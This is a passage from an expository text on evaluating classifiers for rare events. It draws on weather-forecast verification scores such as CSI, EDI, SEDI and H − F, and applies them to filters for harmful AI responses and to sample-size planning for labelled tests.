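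As the threshold rose, accuracy approached 1 for all three methods, which made them hard to tell apart by this metric above 10 millimetres. The hit rates all fell towards zero, but the weather model's stayed highest, followed by persistence and then random forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues used a score designed to recover η and estimated the exponent 1/η − 1 at 0.21 for the weather model and 0.48 for persistence, compared with 1 for random forecasts. A tenfold drop in the base rate would therefore cut the hit rate by about 38% for the weather model, 67% for persistence and 90% for random forecasts.

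The odds ratio rose with the threshold for the weather model but levelled off for persistence. The levelling off does not fit well with the exponent of 0.48, which implies that the odds ratio keeps growing. Sampling error may explain the mismatch, since only about a dozen events are left at a base rate of 0.2%.

Stephenson and colleagues also mention that nobody had documented a weather forecasting system whose hit rate levels off above zero. So as far as they knew, η = 1 was only a theoretical possibility for weather forecasts.

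### The dispute over a rising odds ratio

*Fairplay in the verification of operational quantitative precipitation forecasts* (Göber, Wilson and colleagues, 2004) compared eight years of six-hour forecasts with readings from 42 British rain gauges. The odds ratio was about 10 for slight rain (0.1 millimetres) and about 60 for heavy rain (10 millimetres). The paper took this increase as evidence that the weather model was better at predicting heavy rain than slight rain.

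Most other scores gave the opposite result, as did people's impressions of the forecasts. Göber and colleagues attributed both to neglect of the base rate. When heavy rain was forecast, its odds rose from 1:125 to 2:5, but the forecast was still more likely to be wrong than right because heavy rain is so uncommon. Göber and colleagues suspected that heavy rain has clearer precursors than drizzle, such as a strong low-pressure system that observers have already measured well. They also questioned the common practice of testing new versions of a weather model mainly on extreme cases.

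Wilson and Stephenson, two of the four authors, also worked on the 2008 paper, which gives a different explanation. In the model with η between 1/2 and 1, the odds ratio rises and the hit rate H falls as the event becomes more severe, so a rising odds ratio need not be explained by precursors. The odds ratio's independence from the base rate does not help either, because raising the severity threshold changes H and F as well as the base rate.

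The figures that Göber and colleagues report can make forecasts of rarer events look better or worse, depending on the metric. If the forecasts are unbiased, an odds ratio of 10 when the odds of rain are 1:3 implies a hit rate of about 0.60, and an odds ratio of 60 when the odds are 1:125 implies a hit rate of about 0.26. For the same forecasts, the odds ratio is therefore six times higher for the rarer event, while the hit rate is less than half as high.

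Ferro also gives an example in which two measures of skill move in opposite directions. For daily rainfall forecasts from ERA-40, a European reconstruction of past weather, he estimates η = 0.81 and κ = 1.16. With these values, a drop in the base rate from 10% to 1% lowers the hit rate from 0.68 to 0.39 but raises the odds ratio from about 56 to about 105.

The physical explanation may still be correct. Stephenson and colleagues argue that extreme rain often comes from storms that forecasters can predict in principle, while light rain occurs almost at random. Such storms could be why η is as high as it is. But the rise in the odds ratio shows only that the forecasts stay better than chance at high thresholds, since a much weaker forecasting system would also produce a rise.

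### Why the hit rate can fall to zero despite a strong correlation

A classifier with a good score can still catch almost none of the most severe events. The bivariate normal distribution, the standard model of two correlated variables that each follow a bell curve, illustrates how this happens. Suppose that each case has a true severity and a classifier score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.65. Cases with severity v then have an average score of 0.65v, with a standard deviation of 0.76.

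A recalibrated classifier uses the same threshold for both quantities. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold is 2.33. Cases that only just qualify as events have an average score of 1.51, about 0.8 below the threshold. At a base rate of one in a million, the threshold is 4.75 and the average score is 3.09, so the gap doubles to about 1.7. The scatter of scores around the average stays the same, so a smaller share of events score high enough to be flagged.

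Ferro notes that η = (1 + correlation)/2 for the bivariate normal. A correlation of zero gives 1/2, the value for random flagging, and a correlation of 0.65 gives 0.825, which happens to be the value for the weather model at Eskdalemuir. Only a perfect correlation gives η = 1, so at any lower correlation, even 0.99, the recalibrated hit rate falls towards zero as the event is defined as more severe.

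Statisticians call this **asymptotic independence**. Wadsworth and Tawn (2013), in *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities*, define it through the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is equally extreme, which is the recalibrated hit rate. The two quantities are asymptotically independent if this probability tends to zero, and **asymptotically dependent** if it tends to a positive number. Despite the name, asymptotically independent quantities can be strongly related at every level that anyone has observed. *Multidimensional extremal dependence coefficients* (2017) cites the normal distribution as the classic example.

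Under asymptotic dependence, the probability that an extreme event also has an extreme score stays above zero as the severity threshold rises. Legrand and colleagues describe a simple case. The score X follows a power law, with a probability of 1/u of exceeding any level u above 1, and the true severity is X multiplied by a random factor. If that factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the recalibrated classifier has a hit rate of 0.75 and a CSI of 0.6 at every threshold above 1.5. These values stay constant because the errors grow in proportion to the score.

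The same example shows that recalibration does not always give the best CSI. If the classifier flags every case that would be an event with the larger factor, it catches every event but flags 50% more cases than there are events, which gives a CSI of 0.67.

The CSI can tend to zero even when the classifier is well designed. Legrand and colleagues consider a severity made up of a part that the classifier's inputs determine and random noise that is independent of them. If large values of the noise are far more common than equally large values of the predictable part, the CSI tends to zero for every classifier that flags cases scoring above the severity threshold, even an ideal one that knows the predictable part exactly. In the limit, the ideal classifier's CSI is no better than that of a classifier that never flags anything, although the ideal classifier may be far more useful at any base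 rate that occurs in practice.

### A flagging threshold that stays fixed

All of these limits hold only if the share of flagged cases shrinks along with the share of events. Many content filters have a threshold that the developer sets once, so they flag the same share of traffic whether an evaluator counts all harmful responses as events or only the catastrophic ones. The frequency bias then grows without bound, and the formula for H no longer applies.

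The table below gives exact values for a bivariate normal with a correlation of 0.65 under two rules, recalibrating the classifier at each base rate and always flagging the top 1% of scores. These values are an original calculation, not a published result.

| Base rate (p) | H, recalibrated | H, 1% flagged | CSI, recalibrated | CSI, 1% flagged | OR, recalibrated | OR, 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
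| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.070 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.0062 | 800 | 170 |
| 0.000001 | 0.023 | 0.88 | 0.012 | 0.00009 | 24,000 | 700 |

If the share of flagged cases is fixed, the hit rate rises towards 1 as the event is defined as more severe. The flagging threshold stays at 2.33 standard deviations, while the average score of a case that only just counts as an event rises from 1.51 to 2.42 and then 3.09. The most severe cases therefore tend to score well above the threshold, and the filter catches most of them.

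The CSI falls anyway, and faster than it does for the recalibrated classifier. The CSI is never higher than precision, so it can't exceed p divided by the flagged share either. At a base rate of one in a million, that limit is 0.0001, and the filter's CSI is 0.00009. The filter catches 88% of the events but raises about 11,000 false alarms for each event it catches. Legrand and colleagues prove that, in general, the CSI tends to zero whenever the ratio of flags to events tends to zero or to infinity.

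The metrics for the invented filter for harmful responses from the first section changed in the same way. When the evaluator stopped counting moderately harmful responses as events, the filter's hit rate rose from 0.58 to 0.90 and its CSI fell from 0.29 to 0.11, although its flags were the same. The filter is better at catching the most harmful responses but worse at singling them out, and someone who looked at only one of the two metrics would see only one of these results.

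The recalibrated column also shows that, under the normal distribution, the exponent of the hit rate approaches its limit slowly. The theoretical limit for a correlation of 0.65 is 0.21, but the exponent is about 0.25 between the first two rows and about 0.24 between the last two. The slowly changing factor that the model replaces with κ still affects the hit rate at a base rate of one in a million.

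Under policies between these two rules, the flagged share shrinks, but more slowly than the base rate. Wadsworth and Tawn study how joint probabilities behave when two thresholds rise at different rates like this. For the bivariate normal, the limit of the hit rate depends on whether the average score of an event rises faster than the flagging threshold. If the flagged share shrinks in proportion to p^g, where p is the base rate, the severity threshold grows roughly as the square root of 2 log(1/p), and the flagging threshold grows √g times as fast. With a correlation of 0.65, the average score grows about 0.65 times as fast as the severity threshold. The hit rate therefore tends to 1 if g is less than about 0.42 (0.65 squared) and to 0 if g is larger. If events became 10,000 times rarer, g = 0.42 would mean flagging about one-fiftieth as many cases.

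The hit rate at a fixed threshold also may not rise as the event is defined as more severe. In the normal model, it rises because the most severe cases tend to have unusually high scores. If severity instead includes independent noise with a power-law tail, and the scores are normally distributed, nearly all of the most severe cases are those with very large noise. Their scores are then distributed like those of any other case, so a filter that flags 1% of all traffic eventually catches about 1% of the most severe events.

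## Choosing a measure and a flagging threshold for rare events

The choice of measure makes little difference when classifiers are tested on the same events and recalibrated so that each flags as many cases as there are events. The base rate p is then fixed and the frequency bias B equals 1, so the hit rate H determines the whole contingency table, and every measure that rises with H ranks the classifiers in the same order. The choice matters when classifiers flag different numbers of cases, when the events differ in rarity, or when someone has to choose a flagging threshold.

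As the severity threshold rises and events become rarer, H, the critical success index (CSI) and the odds ratio usually go to zero or infinity. Meteorologists have designed four scores that approach an informative value instead, for use in comparisons across levels of rarity.

### Four scores with a useful limit

Stephenson and colleagues introduced the **extreme dependency score** (EDS) in 2008, adapting an index that statisticians use for joint extremes:

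EDS = (log p − log H) / (log p + log H) = 2 log p / log(pH) − 1.

The product pH is the share of all cases that are hits. A perfect classifier has pH = p, which gives an EDS of 1. A recalibrated classifier that flags at random has pH = p² on average, which gives an EDS of 0. The EDS therefore measures how quickly the share of hits falls as events become rarer.

Hogan, O'Connor and Illingworth proposed a symmetric version (SEDS) in 2009 for cloud forecasts. It replaces p in the numerator with q, the share of cases that the classifier flags:

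SEDS = (log q − log H) / (log p + log H).

Ferro and Stephenson then replaced p with the false-alarm rate F throughout, which gives the **extremal dependence index** (EDI):

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

Their symmetric version, SEDI, adds matching terms for the non-events:

SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)].

For recalibrated classifiers, all four tend to 2η − 1, where η is the tail exponent. Under the model H = κp^(1/η − 1), log H is close to (1/η − 1) log p when p is tiny, because log κ stays fixed while log p keeps growing in size. Putting this into the EDS and cancelling log p gives

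(2 − 1/η) / (1/η) = 2η − 1.

SEDS equals EDS when q = p. A recalibrated classifier has F = p(1 − H)/(1 − p), so log F is close to log p and EDI has the same limit as EDS. SEDI also has this limit, because its two extra terms stay small next to log p.

The classifier modelled on the Eskdalemuir rainfall forecasts, with κ = 1 and an exponent of 0.21, has a limit of 0.65:

| Base rate (p) | H | Odds ratio | EDS | EDI | SEDI |
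|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 36 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 97 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.000001 | 0.055 | 62,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The EDS is constant here only because κ is 1. On the real forecasts, Ferro and Stephenson found that the EDS was positive at every threshold and settled near two-thirds, and that the EDI and SEDI approached the same value.

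SEDI is a rescaled log odds ratio, since its formula simplifies to

SEDI = log OR / −log[H(1 − H)F(1 − F)].

As events become rarer, the numerator and denominator both grow without bound, but their ratio approaches a limit. Yule's Q = (OR − 1)/(OR + 1), an older measure that rescales the odds ratio to the range from −1 to 1, approaches 1 for any classifier whose odds ratio goes to infinity.

The limit depends on η but not κ, so all four scores can approach the same value for two classifiers even if one detects twice as many of the rarest events as the other. Ferro and Stephenson acknowledge that κ may matter too, and they refer readers who want both numbers to Ferro's method, which fits the model directly.

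### Flagging everything, and the need to recalibrate

The invented forecasting system from the first section, with 100 events in its first 1,000 forecasts and 300 in its second, shows what replacing p with F achieves. Ferro and Stephenson also consider a version that issues more forecasts of the event in the second period, so that it is unbiased again:

| Period | p | H | F | EDS | SEDS | EDI | SEDI |
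|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Second, same system | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Second, unbiased again | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Only the mix of cases changes between the first two rows. EDS drops from 0.59 to 0.34 although the system is as good as before, while EDI and SEDI do not change because they depend only on H and F. In the third row, EDI and SEDI fall slightly because H and F have changed.

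A forecaster can also raise the EDS without skill. Flagging every case makes H equal to 1 and log H equal to 0, so the EDS is log p / log p, or 1, the perfect score. False alarms don't enter the formula, so an extra flag never lowers the score. Ferro and Stephenson show that a forecaster who wants the highest expected EDS should flag every case with any chance of being an event.

Meteorologists call this **hedging**, which means issuing a forecast that differs from one's real judgement in order to score better. SEDS, EDI and SEDI are harder to hedge because each falls when F rises and H stays the same. Randomly withdrawing some flags improves SEDS and EDI only if the score is already negative. Numerical experiments suggest that the same holds for SEDI, but there is no proof.

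EDI still has a weakness that matters for small test sets. If a classifier misses no events, log H is 0 and EDI is 1, however many false alarms it raises. A filter that caught all ten harmful responses in a test set and flagged half of the harmless ones would get an EDI of 1. SEDI is undefined when any cell of the table is empty.

Ferro and Stephenson therefore want evaluators to recalibrate before computing any of these scores, and to report the original classifier's frequency bias separately. Recalibration prevents a classifier from raising its EDS by flagging everything. It also guarantees, under mild conditions, that all four scores have the limit 2η − 1. Without recalibration, the limit can depend on how the number of flags changes relative to the number of events.

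The bivariate normal example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. With a correlation of 0.65, the recalibrated classifier has an EDI of 0.52 at a base rate of 1%, 0.55 at one in ten thousand and 0.57 at one in a million, slowly approaching its limit of 0.65. If the classifier always flags the top 1% of scores, its EDI at the same base rates rises from 0.52 to 0.81 and then 0.95, although the underlying scores are equally good in both cases. A developer who compared the unrecalibrated values would conclude that the filter becomes nearly perfect for catastrophic outputs, when at a base rate of one in a million it raises about 11,000 false alarms per hit.

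The drawback of recalibration is that the result no longer describes the classifier as its operator runs it. Ferro and Stephenson distinguish actual performance, at one flagging threshold, from potential performance, which depends on the whole ROC curve. A recalibrated EDI is evidence about how well the scores separate extreme events from everything else. Anyone staffing a review team needs H, F and precision at the threshold in use.

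### Treating the CSI as a risk

Legrand and colleagues prefer a measure that practitioners can interpret easily. They begin with the error rate, (b + c)/n, which goes to zero for a classifier that never flags anything. Dividing the error rate by p corrects this, since the never-flag rule then scores 1, but the always-flag rule now scores close to 1/p and looks far worse, although both rules are useless. Dividing instead by the share of cases that are events, flagged, or both gives

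R = (b + c) / (a + b + c) = 1 − CSI.

This risk lies between 0 and 1, with 0 for a perfect classifier. It is 1 for the never-flag rule and 1 − p for the always-flag rule, so the always-flag rule's risk also approaches 1 as events become rarer.

The risk's limit follows from the CSI's limit. A recalibrated classifier that still catches half of the most extreme events has a limiting risk of two-thirds. Under asymptotic independence, even a good classifier has the same limiting risk as the never-flag rule.

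Sometimes no better classifier is available. Legrand and colleagues prove this for the previous section's example, in which severity is the sum of a predictable part and independent noise with a much heavier tail. A classifier in that example flags a case when its score exceeds the severity threshold u.

The proof only needs to cover classifiers whose number of flags is comparable to the number of events, since the CSI of any other classifier goes to zero anyway. A flagged case can have a severity above u only if its predictable part or its noise exceeds u/2. The noise is independent of the score, so it is no more likely to exceed u/2 in a flagged case than in any other, and that probability goes to zero as u rises. Cases with a predictable part above u/2 become vanishingly rare compared with cases where the noise exceeds u/2. For a power law, the noise exceeds u/2 only a constant factor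 more often than it exceeds u, so the number of such cases is comparable to the number of flags. Cases with a predictable part above u/2 are therefore a vanishing share of the flagged cases. Precision goes to zero, and so does the CSI, since it can't be higher than precision.

A CSI near zero can thus result from an unpredictable event as well as from a bad classifier. To tell classifiers apart in this situation, Legrand and colleagues propose a **conditional risk**, which is R computed only on cases where severity and score both exceed εu, for a chosen fraction ε. In their tail model, this risk has a limit below 1 even under asymptotic independence, and the limit falls as η rises if the other parameters stay the same.

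They test it on 10,000 simulated cases in which the noise has a heavier tail than the one useful input, and the top 3% of severities count as events. Five standard methods, including logistic regression and random forests, all score near 1 on the ordinary risk. On the conditional risk, with ε set to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, a linear classifier is clearly the best, as it should be because the simulated relationship is linear, and a decision tree is second.

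The second test uses summer river flow in the upper Danube basin, where the classifiers predict high flow at a downstream station from flow at two stations on tributaries. Logistic regression with a penalty on unhelpful variables seems best by both risks, and the ranking "appears to be insensitive" to the choice of metric, although the paper's introduction says it will show that this choice can change the ranking. With 428 observations and about 20 events in each test set, a small difference would be hard to detect.

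The conditional risk also leaves out the most worrying misses. If a catastrophic response gets a very low harm score, below εu, it doesn't count as an error. The measure can help a researcher compare how two classifiers order cases that are fairly serious both in fact and by the classifier's score, but a low value does not show that a filter is safe.

### The argument for H − F

The philosophers Ebert and Milne argue that the **Peirce skill score**, H − F, is the only existing skill score that suits forecasts of rare and severe events. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed it in 1884 in response to Finley's tornado forecasts, which score 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.52. Doctors call the score Youden's index, and balanced accuracy in machine learning is (1 + H − F)/2.

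They set three conditions:

- The score must correct for hits that happen by chance. H − F does so because random flagging makes H and F equal on average.
- It must have the right "direction of fit", an idea they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper's purchases should match the shopping list, but a detective who records the purchases has to make the list match them. A forecaster is in the detective's position, so the score should take the events as given and ask how well the forecasts fit them. H and F do this, whereas precision takes the flags as given.
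- It must count a miss as worse than a false alarm. In H − F, each miss costs one divided by the number of events, and each false alarm costs one divided by the number of non-events, which is much less when events are rare.

To illustrate the third condition, Ebert and Milne compare two invented sets of 511 forecasts, each with 5 hits and 500 correct rejections. Forecast A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and forecast B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both have an accuracy of 98.8% and the same Heidke skill score, which measures the reduction in errors compared with chance, but H − F is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B. The comparison is imperfect because A covers six events and B covers ten, so the two can't be forecasts of the same weather.

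The first condition has a longer history under the name **equitability**. In 1992, Gandin and Murphy required that all random forecasts, including constant ones, get the same expected score. They also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four cells, with weights that depend on nothing in the table except the base rate. Only H − F and linear functions of it meet both requirements.

Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, defend the first requirement, that all random forecasters have the same expected score, but see no need for the second, that the score be a weighted sum. If one random forecaster can expect a higher score than another by flagging more often, a forecaster with some skill may score below it and would do better to guess. The weighted sum has no comparable justification, and it rules out the logarithms that let scores such as SEDS keep a useful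 limit as events become rarer.

Many scores, including the "equitable threat score" (a later name for Gilbert's chance-corrected measure), meet the first requirement only in very large samples, and for rare events the samples have to be enormous. With a base rate of 2% and 1,000 cases, Hogan and colleagues calculate that unbiased random forecasts get an average SEDS of about −0.5 instead of 0. The average comes within 0.01 of zero only with more than 25,000 cases. It is so low at 1,000 cases because such forecasts produce 0.4 hits on average, and about two-thirds of the time they produce none, which makes SEDS −1.

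H − F avoids this problem, but it is not the only candidate, despite what Ebert and Milne write. They say that nearly every other measure in the forecasting literature treats misses and false alarms alike, but Ferro and Stephenson had already noted that EDI and SEDI do not. Both measures depend only on H and F, and both are zero for random flagging in large samples. They also score forecast A higher, at 0.92 against 0.80 for EDI and 0.94 against 0.82 for SEDI.

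H − F weights errors by the base rate rather than by their consequences, which is a weakness as well as a strength. One miss counts as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms, which is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999,999 at one in a million, whether the event is a fraudulent payment or a release of nerve gas. Ebert and Milne concede that this weighting would be a liability for severe events that are common. It can also be a liability for very rare events that are not severe enough to justify so many false alarms.

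The choice of measure affects which threshold looks best. One method of avalanche forecasting looks up the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. In the data that Ebert and Milne re-examine, H − F is highest at k = 2 for Switzerland and k = 3 for Scotland, while the Heidke score is highest at 3 and 5. Accuracy would favour never forecasting an avalanche in Switzerland, since at most 30% of the positive forecasts there were right. Ebert and Milne would use accuracy to break ties between equally skilful forecasts, but would not use precision even for that. This is defensible for grading a forecaster's skill, but an operator deciding whether to close a road or read a thousand flagged responses needs to know the precision.

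The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, recommended a wider range of measures in its 2014 advice on yes/no forecasts of rare events. It made only the four counts in the table mandatory. It highly recommended the frequency bias, accuracy, the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and the equitable threat score. Its third tier, "recommended", contains H − F, F, the CSI, the Heidke score, the odds ratio, a rescaled odds ratio and EDI. Ranking accuracy above H − F is hard to defend for rare events. But making the four counts mandatory is the best part of the advice, because they are enough to calculate every other measure discussed here.

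### The flagging threshold that each measure favours

The choice of measure also determines the flagging threshold when a developer tunes a classifier to maximise that measure. Suppose the classifier gives each case an accurate probability r of being an event, so that three in ten cases with r = 0.3 are events. The best threshold is then the value of r above which flagging one more case raises the measure on average.

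**Accuracy.** Flagging the case is correct with probability r, and not flagging it is correct with probability 1 − r. Flagging therefore gives higher expected accuracy when r is above 1/2.

**H − F.** With n cases in total, flagging a case that has probability r of being an event adds r/(np) to H on average and (1 − r)/(n(1 − p)) to F. The increase in H is larger than the increase in F when r/(1 − r) exceeds p/(1 − p), which happens when r is above p. Maximizing H − F therefore means flagging every case that is more likely than average to be an event.

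**CSI.** The number of events, a + c, is fixed, so CSI = a/(a + c + b). A flag adds r to the numerator and 1 − r to the denominator on average, which raises the ratio if r/(1 − r) is greater than the current CSI. If the developer flags the most probable cases first and stops when this no longer holds, the CSI has reached its best attainable value, CSI*. The threshold is

r > CSI* / (1 + CSI*).

The flagging threshold that maximizes CSI is never above 1/2, and it is 0.2 for a classifier whose best CSI is 0.25. The same threshold maximizes the F1 score and equals half of the best attainable F1.

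**Expected cost.** If a miss costs M times as much as a false alarm, not flagging costs rM on average and flagging costs 1 − r. Flagging is cheaper when

r > 1 / (1 + M).

With M = 100, the threshold is just under 1%.

The other three rules can be compared by the value of M that each corresponds to in the cost rule: 1 for accuracy, 1/CSI* for the CSI, and (1 − p)/p for H − F. The EDS without recalibration corresponds to an infinite M. For EDI and SEDI, Ferro and Stephenson say only that the threshold is a complicated function of the table, so neither gives a developer a simple rule. If a developer knows roughly what a miss and a false alarm cost, it makes more sense to use those costs directly than to adopt the ones a measure implies.

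### A threshold that stays put as events become rarer

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that most common measures fail for rare events because their best thresholds drift to 0 or 1. He proposes a family of "rare-event-stable" measures whose thresholds stay strictly in between. The main one is

M = H / (αF + 1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses an institution's attitude to false alarms. He also counts H − F as stable, though he finds it too rigid because it has nothing to adjust.

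The mathematical claim is correct for a threshold on a raw score. The likelihood ratio of a score is the rate at which events get that score divided by the rate at which non-events do. The best threshold for H − F is where this ratio equals 1, and for Nikolopoulos's measure it is where the ratio equals αH/(αF + 1 − α). Neither condition contains p, so the threshold doesn't move if events become rarer while the score distributions of events and non-events stay the same.

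A fixed score threshold corresponds to a lower probability of an event as the base rate p falls. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which the odds that a case is an event equal the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). Whether the threshold is still usable depends on how many false alarms it produces.

This can be calculated for one of the paper's own simulated settings, in which the scores of events follow a Beta(5, 3) distribution and those of non-events a Beta(2, 8), both between 0 and 1. The figures are exact values for those distributions, not the paper's simulation results:

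| Rule | Score threshold, p = 1% | H | False alarms per hit | Score threshold, p = one in a million | H | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| CSI or F1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Cost, M = 100 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 8.7 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 32 |
| H − F | 0.39 | 0.91 | 8.7 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 88,000 |
| Nikolopoulos, α = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 9.7 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 98,000 |

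When the event occurs once in a million cases, the two stable rules still catch more than nine events in ten, but they flag 8% or 9% of all traffic. The CSI rule catches only one event in twenty, but it flags only about a dozen cases for each event it catches. Its score threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.87, while the event probability at that threshold falls from 30% to 3%, so "drifting to 1" describes only the raw score.

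The cost rule shows that a threshold that drifts with the base rate need not be a defect. At a base rate of 1%, the rule's threshold is very close to the H − F threshold. At one in a million it moves to a much higher score, because an event is much less likely at the same score while the costs are unchanged. Keeping the threshold at 0.39 would be worthwhile only if a miss were roughly a million times as costly as a false alarm.

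Nikolopoulos accepts that the flagging threshold drifts if the harm from each type of error is fixed. He replies that in fields such as systemic financial risk, a miss does more harm as the event becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/p. That is plausible if the event is rarer because the evaluator has raised the severity cutoff, since a catastrophe may well be ten times as bad as a more common accident. But raising the cutoff would also change the score distributions, so the flagging threshold would no longer be guaranteed to stay constant. If only the mix of cases changes, the distributions can stay fixed, but a missed event does the same harm as before. The mathematics and the argument about harm therefore apply to different kinds of rarity.

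His test on real data belongs to the second kind. He trained a model to predict serious loan delinquency, which affected 6.64% of borrowers in the test set, then removed delinquent borrowers until the base rate was as low as 0.1%. A delinquent loan costs the lender as much in the thinned data as in the original. The model's probabilities also stayed the same, so they no longer matched the data. A forecast of 4% that was accurate at the original base rate should be about 0.06% at a base rate of 0.1%.

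The paper's evidence of stability is also mixed. The gap between the highest and lowest thresholds was 0.03 to 0.16 for the new measure, depending on α, and 0.55 for F1. Relative to their averages, however, the new measure's thresholds varied by 35% to 52%, and the F1 thresholds by 34%. The abstract gives the new measure's thresholds as 4% to 9%, but the results give averages of 1% to 4%. The paper's formula for F1 also omits misses, although the F1 threshold rises with the correct formula too, as the CSI row of the table shows.

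The proposal is useful in that institutions would state their preferences openly, through α. Setting an explicit M does this more directly, and a manager can easily understand M and dispute it.

### Matching the measure to the question

No single measure covers both the comparison of classifiers across levels of rarity and the day-to-day running of one of them, so the choice has to start from the question:

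| Question | Measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| How many flags will be right? | Precision at the base rate of deployment | Changes whenever the base rate does |
| How many events will the classifier catch with the reviewers available? | H at the share of cases they can review | Says nothing about how severe the missed events are |
| Has the classifier changed, or only the mix of cases? | H and F, reported separately | Both can change if the kinds of events or non-events change |
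| Does it beat random flagging? | H − F | Can be high even when nearly all flags are wrong |
| How well do flags match events when nobody can count correct rejections? | CSI | Tends to zero for many good classifiers as events become rarer |
| How well does performance hold up as events become more severe? | EDI or SEDI after recalibration, with the original frequency bias | Leaves out κ; EDI is 1 with no misses, and SEDI needs four non-empty cells |
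| Which classifier orders serious cases better when every CSI is near zero? | Conditional risk | Leaves out severe events with very low scores |
| Where should the flagging threshold be? | Expected cost, with a stated M | Needs accurate probabilities as well as costs |

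## How many labelled events a direct test needs

To measure a classifier's hit rate H, a person or a program has to label cases as events or non-events. The simplest test is to label a random sample of cases and count how many of the events the classifier flagged. When events are rare, nearly all of the labels go to non-events, which give no information about H.

Suppose the sample contains m events and the classifier catches each of them independently with probability H. The standard error of the estimated hit rate is then √(H(1 − H)/m), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a margin of L on either side, the evaluator needs

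m = 1.96² × H(1 − H) / L²

events. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a margin of 5 points, m is 246. The base rate p does not appear in this formula, but it determines how many cases the evaluator has to label to find that many events, which is m/p on average. That comes to about 25,000 cases at a base rate of 1%, and about 25 million at one in a hundred thousand. A margin of 10 points requires only 62 events, but at the lower base rate even those take about six million random cases. If most of the events come from a few users who repeat the same request, they are not independent and the true margin is wider.

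Medical researchers plan studies with the same calculation, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives as Buderer's formula. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* applies this kind of calculation to tests for an enzyme deficiency. For an expected hit rate of 0.8 and an interval ten points wide, a study needs 264 people with the deficiency, however common it is. That means 2,640 participants in total if 10% of people have the deficiency and 1,320 if 20% do. Estimating the false-alarm rate F takes far fewer participants. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) assumes a hit rate H of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a prevalence of 10%. Estimating each rate to within 5 points then takes 1,383 participants for H and 82 for F.

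Other measures have the same limit. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a rule of thumb in which the standard error of the AUROC is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller class. This bound is 0.079 with 40 events and 0.041 with 150, no matter how many non-events there are. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) has a similar result for a test of whether a variable is related to a rare outcome. In large samples, the behaviour of the test statistic depends on the number of events, not the number of non-events.

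Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) point out in *Needle in a Haystack* that the number of random labels needed to estimate accuracy does not grow as events become rarer. A few thousand labels can therefore give a precise estimate of a filter's accuracy while leaving its hit rate unknown.

### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The formula for m relies on a normal approximation, which fails when counts are small. If a classifier catches 8 of 10 events, the approximate interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although a hit rate can't exceed 1. An **exact binomial interval** is calculated from the binomial probabilities of the counts instead. In this example, it contains every hit rate at which the probability of 8 or more hits and the probability of 8 or fewer hits are both at least 2.5%, and it runs from 0.44 to 0.97. Exact intervals tend to be a little wider than approximate ones, which would explain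 why the enzyme study needs 264 cases rather than 246.

The approximation is worst when the classifier makes no errors, because the standard error is then zero. If the true error rate is x, the probability of seeing n cases without an error is (1 − x)^n. This equals 5% when x is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this **rule of three**, an evaluator who sees no errors in n cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. The rule is a good approximation when n is above about 30. If a filter catches all ten harmful outputs in a test set, the exact 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%.

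The same rule gives the number of benign cases needed to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. At a base rate of one in a hundred thousand and a hit rate of 0.9, half of the flags are right only if F is about 0.000009. Showing that F is below this target takes about 330,000 benign cases (3/0.000009) with no false alarms, or about 530,000 with one. A classifier has a good chance of passing only if its true F is well below the target. If its true F is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 330,000 benign cases without a false alarm.

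Such a test is still practical because nobody has to read the unflagged cases. The evaluator runs the classifier on 330,000 ordinary outputs, nearly all of them benign, and checks only the ones it flags. The evaluator can't use this shortcut to measure the hit rate.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged cases separately

In **stratified sampling**, the evaluator divides the cases into groups, called strata, and labels a random sample from each. The evaluator then multiplies the share of events in each sample by the size of its group to estimate the number of events in that group. For a filter, the obvious groups are the flagged and the unflagged outputs.

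Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 10 million outputs. Reviewers label 500 flagged outputs and find that 100 are harmful. Precision is about 20%, with an exact interval from 17% to 24%, so the filter has caught about 2,000 harmful outputs. The reviewers also label 5,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful. If they had instead labelled a random sample of 5,500 outputs from all traffic, it would have contained only five or six flagged ones, far too few to estimate precision.

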